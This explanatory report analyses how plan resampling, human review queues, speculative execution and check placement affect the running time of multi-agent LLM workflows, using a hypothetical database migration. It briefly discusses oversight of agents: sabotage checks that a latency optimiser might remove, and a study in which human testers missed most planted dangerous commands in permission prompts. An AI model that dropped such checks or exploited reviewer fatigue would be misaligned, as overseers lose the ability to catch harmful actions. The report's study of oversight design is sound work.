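| Benchmark | One direct answer | Fastest of three other multi-agent systems | LAMaS without the delay penalty | LAMaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.4 s (87.5%) | 32.3 s (93.3%) | 15.8 s (93.6%) | 11.7 s (93.7%) |
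| HumanEval | 10.2 s (84.7%) | 47.3 s (93.4%) | 35.6 s (95.7%) | 21.0 s (95.4%) |
| MATH | 10.2 s (50.6%) | 60.7 s (50.8%) | 35.3 s (53.2%) | 28.4 s (53.3%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.7 s (54.5%) | 46.7 s (64.3%) | 22.5 s (66.3%) | 14.8 s (66.3%) |

LAMaS took 53% to 68% less time than the fastest of the other three systems. Much of that advantage remained without the delay penalty, which cut LAMaS's time by 19% to 41%. Penalising all agents equally, instead of by their place in the graph, made LAMaS 9% to 12% slower. When Shi and colleagues added their method to two of the other systems, those systems became 27% to 39% faster with about the same accuracy.

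LAMaS did less well in a separate test. *Optimize Once, Execute Fast* (2026) compared eleven methods on seven benchmarks, using a different model, and LAMaS had the second-best average rank for speed but the second-worst for accuracy. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, for example, it took 8.4 seconds and got 67.0% right, while another method, AFlow, took 11.0 seconds and got 76.0% right. The paper's own method, LAWA, was the fastest on six of the seven benchmarks and more accurate than LAMaS on all of them, so a short critical path doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

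LAWA shortens a workflow partly by removing agents when a trained model predicts that accuracy won't fall. A check for rare sabotage delays every job but hardly ever changes a benchmark score, so an optimiser like this would probably remove it. Anyone using such an optimiser should exclude these checks from it.

### Where the time goes

The questions in these tests take seconds to answer. In *DynAMO*, Kushwaha, Vardhan and colleagues (2026) studied somewhat longer jobs, in which agents diagnose faults in simulated industrial equipment. A planner writes a graph of typically three to five subtasks, and a program rejects any graph that names an unknown agent or contains a cycle. Running independent subtasks in parallel reduced the median time from 308.5 to 190.5 seconds. About 40% of the plans had at least one branch that could run in parallel, and plans that were essentially a single chain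 gained little.

Model inference and orchestration took 91% of the time and tools took 9%. The tool delays were simulated, at 0.8 to 2.5 seconds per call, so the split could be quite different for an agent that waits 30 minutes for a trial run. Kushwaha and colleagues say the planner's time is negligible because it plans only once per job, but they give no figure.

Planning is sometimes slower. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026), one agent writes a mathematical formulation of a scheduling problem and another turns it into code. In one workflow, the first agent produced only 1.7% of the tokens but took 30% of the time, because it wrote the formulation in a single long call. Drawing three more formulations one after another would nearly double that workflow's running time but add little to its cost.

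### Drawing four plans before dispatch

Suppose the database job takes 117 minutes without any checks, including 2 minutes to write a plan. The overseer then draws four plans instead of one and spends 1 minute comparing them. This adds 7 minutes to the job if the overseer draws the plans one after another, because they take 8 minutes to write instead of 2. If it draws them in parallel, they still take 2 minutes, and only the 1-minute comparison adds to the delay.

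An orchestrator that replans five times goes through six rounds of planning. The table assumes that all other work stops during each round and that the new plans don't change the length of the remaining work.

| | Planned once | Replanned five times |
|---|---|---|
| One plan per round, no comparison | 117 min | 127 min |
| Four plans in sequence, then a comparison | 124 min (+6%) | 169 min (+33%) |
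| Four plans in parallel, then a comparison | 118 min (+1%) | 133 min (+5%) |

Drawing plans in parallel saves time but not money, since six rounds still take 24 planning calls instead of 6. It also requires enough computing capacity to handle the simultaneous calls. In a stress test by Kushwaha and colleagues, the average time per job rose from 95 seconds with one job to 266 seconds with five at once. With 20 at once, nearly all failed, mainly because they overloaded the shared model service.

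More planning can also save time later. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), having the orchestrator reason before each action added only 0.6 seconds per question, because it then needed about half as many turns and tool calls. The same reasoning by the other agents added 6.1 seconds, since it didn't reduce the number of calls. Reasoning before each action isn't the same as resampling, but the result suggests that the 7 minutes in the example are an upper estimate if the chosen plan is better than the first draft. A selector that does hardly better than chance wouldn't save time this way.

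### Waiting for a review or working on

Human review usually takes longer than an automated comparison. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to review the schema (B), starting as soon as it is ready. If C, D and E wait for the review, the job finishes 15 minutes late even when the reviewer approves the schema. If they start immediately, the review adds no delay when the schema is approved.

If the reviewer rejects the schema, B's agent needs another 20 minutes to redo it, and the job finishes 35 minutes late whether or not C, D and E have already started. If they have, each of their agents also has to discard 15 minutes of work.

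| Outcome | Delay if the agents wait | Delay if they work on | Extra work discarded if they work on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 15 min | 0 min | 0 agent-min |
| Rejected | 35 min | 35 min | 45 agent-min |
| Average with 20% rejected | 19 min | 7 min | 9 agent-min |
| Average with 39% rejected | 23 min | 14 min | 18 agent-min |

At a 20% rejection rate, continuing to work while a plan awaits approval saves 12 minutes and wastes 9 agent-minutes on average. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve. At that rate, continuing to work saves about 9 minutes and wastes about 18 agent-minutes.

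Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an earlier finish is worth. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, gives a rule for such decisions. If the early work is usable with probability P, would save time worth V and costs C, start it when

PV - (1 - P)C ≥ (1 - α)C,

where α runs from 0 for a user who mainly wants to save money to 1 for one who mainly wants to save time. With a 20% rejection rate, P is 0.8 and C is 45 agent-minutes. At α = 1, working on is worthwhile if finishing a minute earlier is worth at least 0.75 agent-minutes. At α = 0, it has to be worth 4.5. Fareed designed the rule for subtasks that start from a guess at the previous result and tested it only on synthetic data, but the arithmetic also fits a finished result that is awaiting review.

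Many users aren't in a great hurry. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) found that 66% of the deployed systems it surveyed could take minutes or longer to respond. Of the 20 systems it studied in depth, 15 could work in the background while people did other things. For such systems, waiting may be the better choice if a rejection would waste a lot of work.

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that starts later subtasks while a language model reviews earlier output, then discards their results if the review changes that output too much. Compared with waiting for each check, this reduced the average time to a fully checked answer by 22% on instruction-following tasks, 31% on maths and 49% on programming. At the 99th percentile, the time for maths fell by only 5.5%.

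The time saved by continuing to work during a check depends on how often the check leaves the result unchanged. For instruction, coding and maths steps, the rate was commonly above 60% to 80%, but for steps that used tools, some checks kept only 10% to 13% of outputs. If the schema reviewer approved only 13% of designs, continuing to work during the review would, on average, save 2 minutes and waste 39 agent-minutes.

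Ro and colleagues also start only the subtasks that should finish before the check does. Under that rule, C, D and E would wait, because each takes longer than 15 minutes. This avoids half-finished work but saves no time in the database example.

### Effects that can't wait for the verdict

The calculation treats a rejected schema as a loss of time and work only. This is correct as long as the early subtasks have no lasting outside effects. Fareed allows a subtask to start early only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

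- It changes nothing outside the system, like a search or a draft.
- Running it again overwrites the first result instead of adding a second one.
- The system can hold back its effects until the check is complete.

*AOSpec* (2026) describes running early actions in isolated copies of the environment to contain their effects. The method uses a result only if the agent chooses the predicted action and the original environment hasn't changed since the copy was made.

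In the database job, the script, the reports and the tests are only drafts, and the trial run (F) can use an isolated copy. The switch of live traffic (G) and the deletion (H) have to wait for every pending review of the work they depend on. This limits how much delay agents can avoid by continuing to work during a review. If nobody is free to review the schema for two hours, its approval comes at minute 165 of the job. Agents that waited for it would finish 135 minutes late. Agents that kept working would complete F at minute 100 and then stop before G, so they would finish 65 minutes late. If the reviewer instead rejected the schema at minute 165, they would lose 120 agent-minutes of work, in addition to the 20 spent on the schema itself.

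### When one person reviews everything

The seven reviews delay the job by 75 minutes if someone is always free to begin the next one. But suppose one person does all the reviews in order of arrival. If the reports arrive shortly before the migration script, the script waits 10 minutes while the person reads them, and the job finishes 85 minutes late. Reviewing the script first would avoid the extra 10 minutes, because no other step depends on the reports yet.

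In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled a similar problem, in which several agents have questions for the same person and can search for the answers or do other work while they wait. They proved that no rule that looks at each agent separately is always optimal. In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks each, a rule that also estimated how much each pair of tasks would delay each other reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

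Their model also shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while it works. In the database job, the orchestrator could ask how many addresses a customer may have as soon as A starts. The question would cause no delay if the answer came within ten minutes, and it might prevent the mistake.

A growing queue can also make the reviews less careful. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review did no obvious damage at this company.

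### Where checks belong

A check saves time on average if the delay it prevents is greater than the delay it causes. If the schema allows only one address per customer and nobody notices until minute 100, the job finishes 90 minutes late. Different checks could catch the mistake, or a similar one in the script, before then:

| Check | Delay if there is no fault | Share of jobs in which it must catch a fault to save time |
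|---|---|---|
| Comparing parallel drafts before the first dispatch | 1 min | about 1% |
| Reviewing the schema while other agents wait | 15 min | about 21% |
| Reviewing the schema while other agents work on | 0 min | any |
| Reviewing the script while the trial run waits | 15 min | 50% |

A check before the first dispatch needs to catch very few faults to save time overall, because it is quick and a new plan takes only 2 minutes. If the agents wait during a 15-minute review of the schema, the review has to catch a fault in about one job in five to break even. If they keep working, the review saves time whenever it catches a fault, but each wrongly rejected schema delays the job by 35 minutes. It would then have to catch about two real faults for every three false alarms to break even.

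A check is more valuable when a fault would affect more of the plan or would otherwise take longer to appear. The script affects half the plan, but reviewing it separately rarely saves time because the trial run tests it straight afterwards.

Ro and colleagues inserted faults into more than 100 workflows and got a partly different ranking. Faults in the last subtask did the most damage to the final answer, followed by faults in the first. Among the other subtasks, faults did the most damage in those that combined many inputs, while the number of subtasks directly after the faulty one hardly mattered. Under their rule, the overseer would check H first, then A, then F and G, and then B.

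The reason is that later agents often corrected errors from the middle of a workflow. This is a good argument against checking every subtask with a large footprint, but it applies only if the later agents can recognise the error. The agents working on the script and the tests may be unable to tell that customers need two addresses. The experiment also measured damage to the answer rather than lost work, and the number of direct successors isn't the same as the footprint. In the database job, for example, A has the largest footprint but only one direct successor.

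For irreversible subtasks, the delay matters less than the possible damage. A review just before the deletion delays nothing else, because customers are already using the new database. The reviewer should see the command as well as the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a low-level detail. For example, the plan may correctly call for deleting the old copy, while the command names the live database.

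A few well-placed reviews are also better than many routine ones. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt per session with a dangerous command. The testers caught only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In normal use, people reject only 3% of single permission requests, compared with 39% of plans. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may just need changes more often.

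### Measurements that are missing

The review times and rejection rates in these examples are mostly invented because operators publish little about either. Anthropic has reported how long Claude Code works per turn, but that doesn't show how much of a job's duration comes from checks. The 39% rejection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the plans were rejected because they were unsound and how many because users had changed their minds.

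*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording data about human approval, including how long it takes and how often people edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends recording how long people take to respond and to take over competently when control passes to them, and what the agent does in the meantime. To estimate the delay to a whole workflow, an operator would also need to record which subtasks were waiting for each review, how long the request waited in a queue, how often the orchestrator replanned, and how much work the agents discarded after a rejection. If the operator also recorded when every subtask started and finished, they could recalculate the critical path with and without each check.
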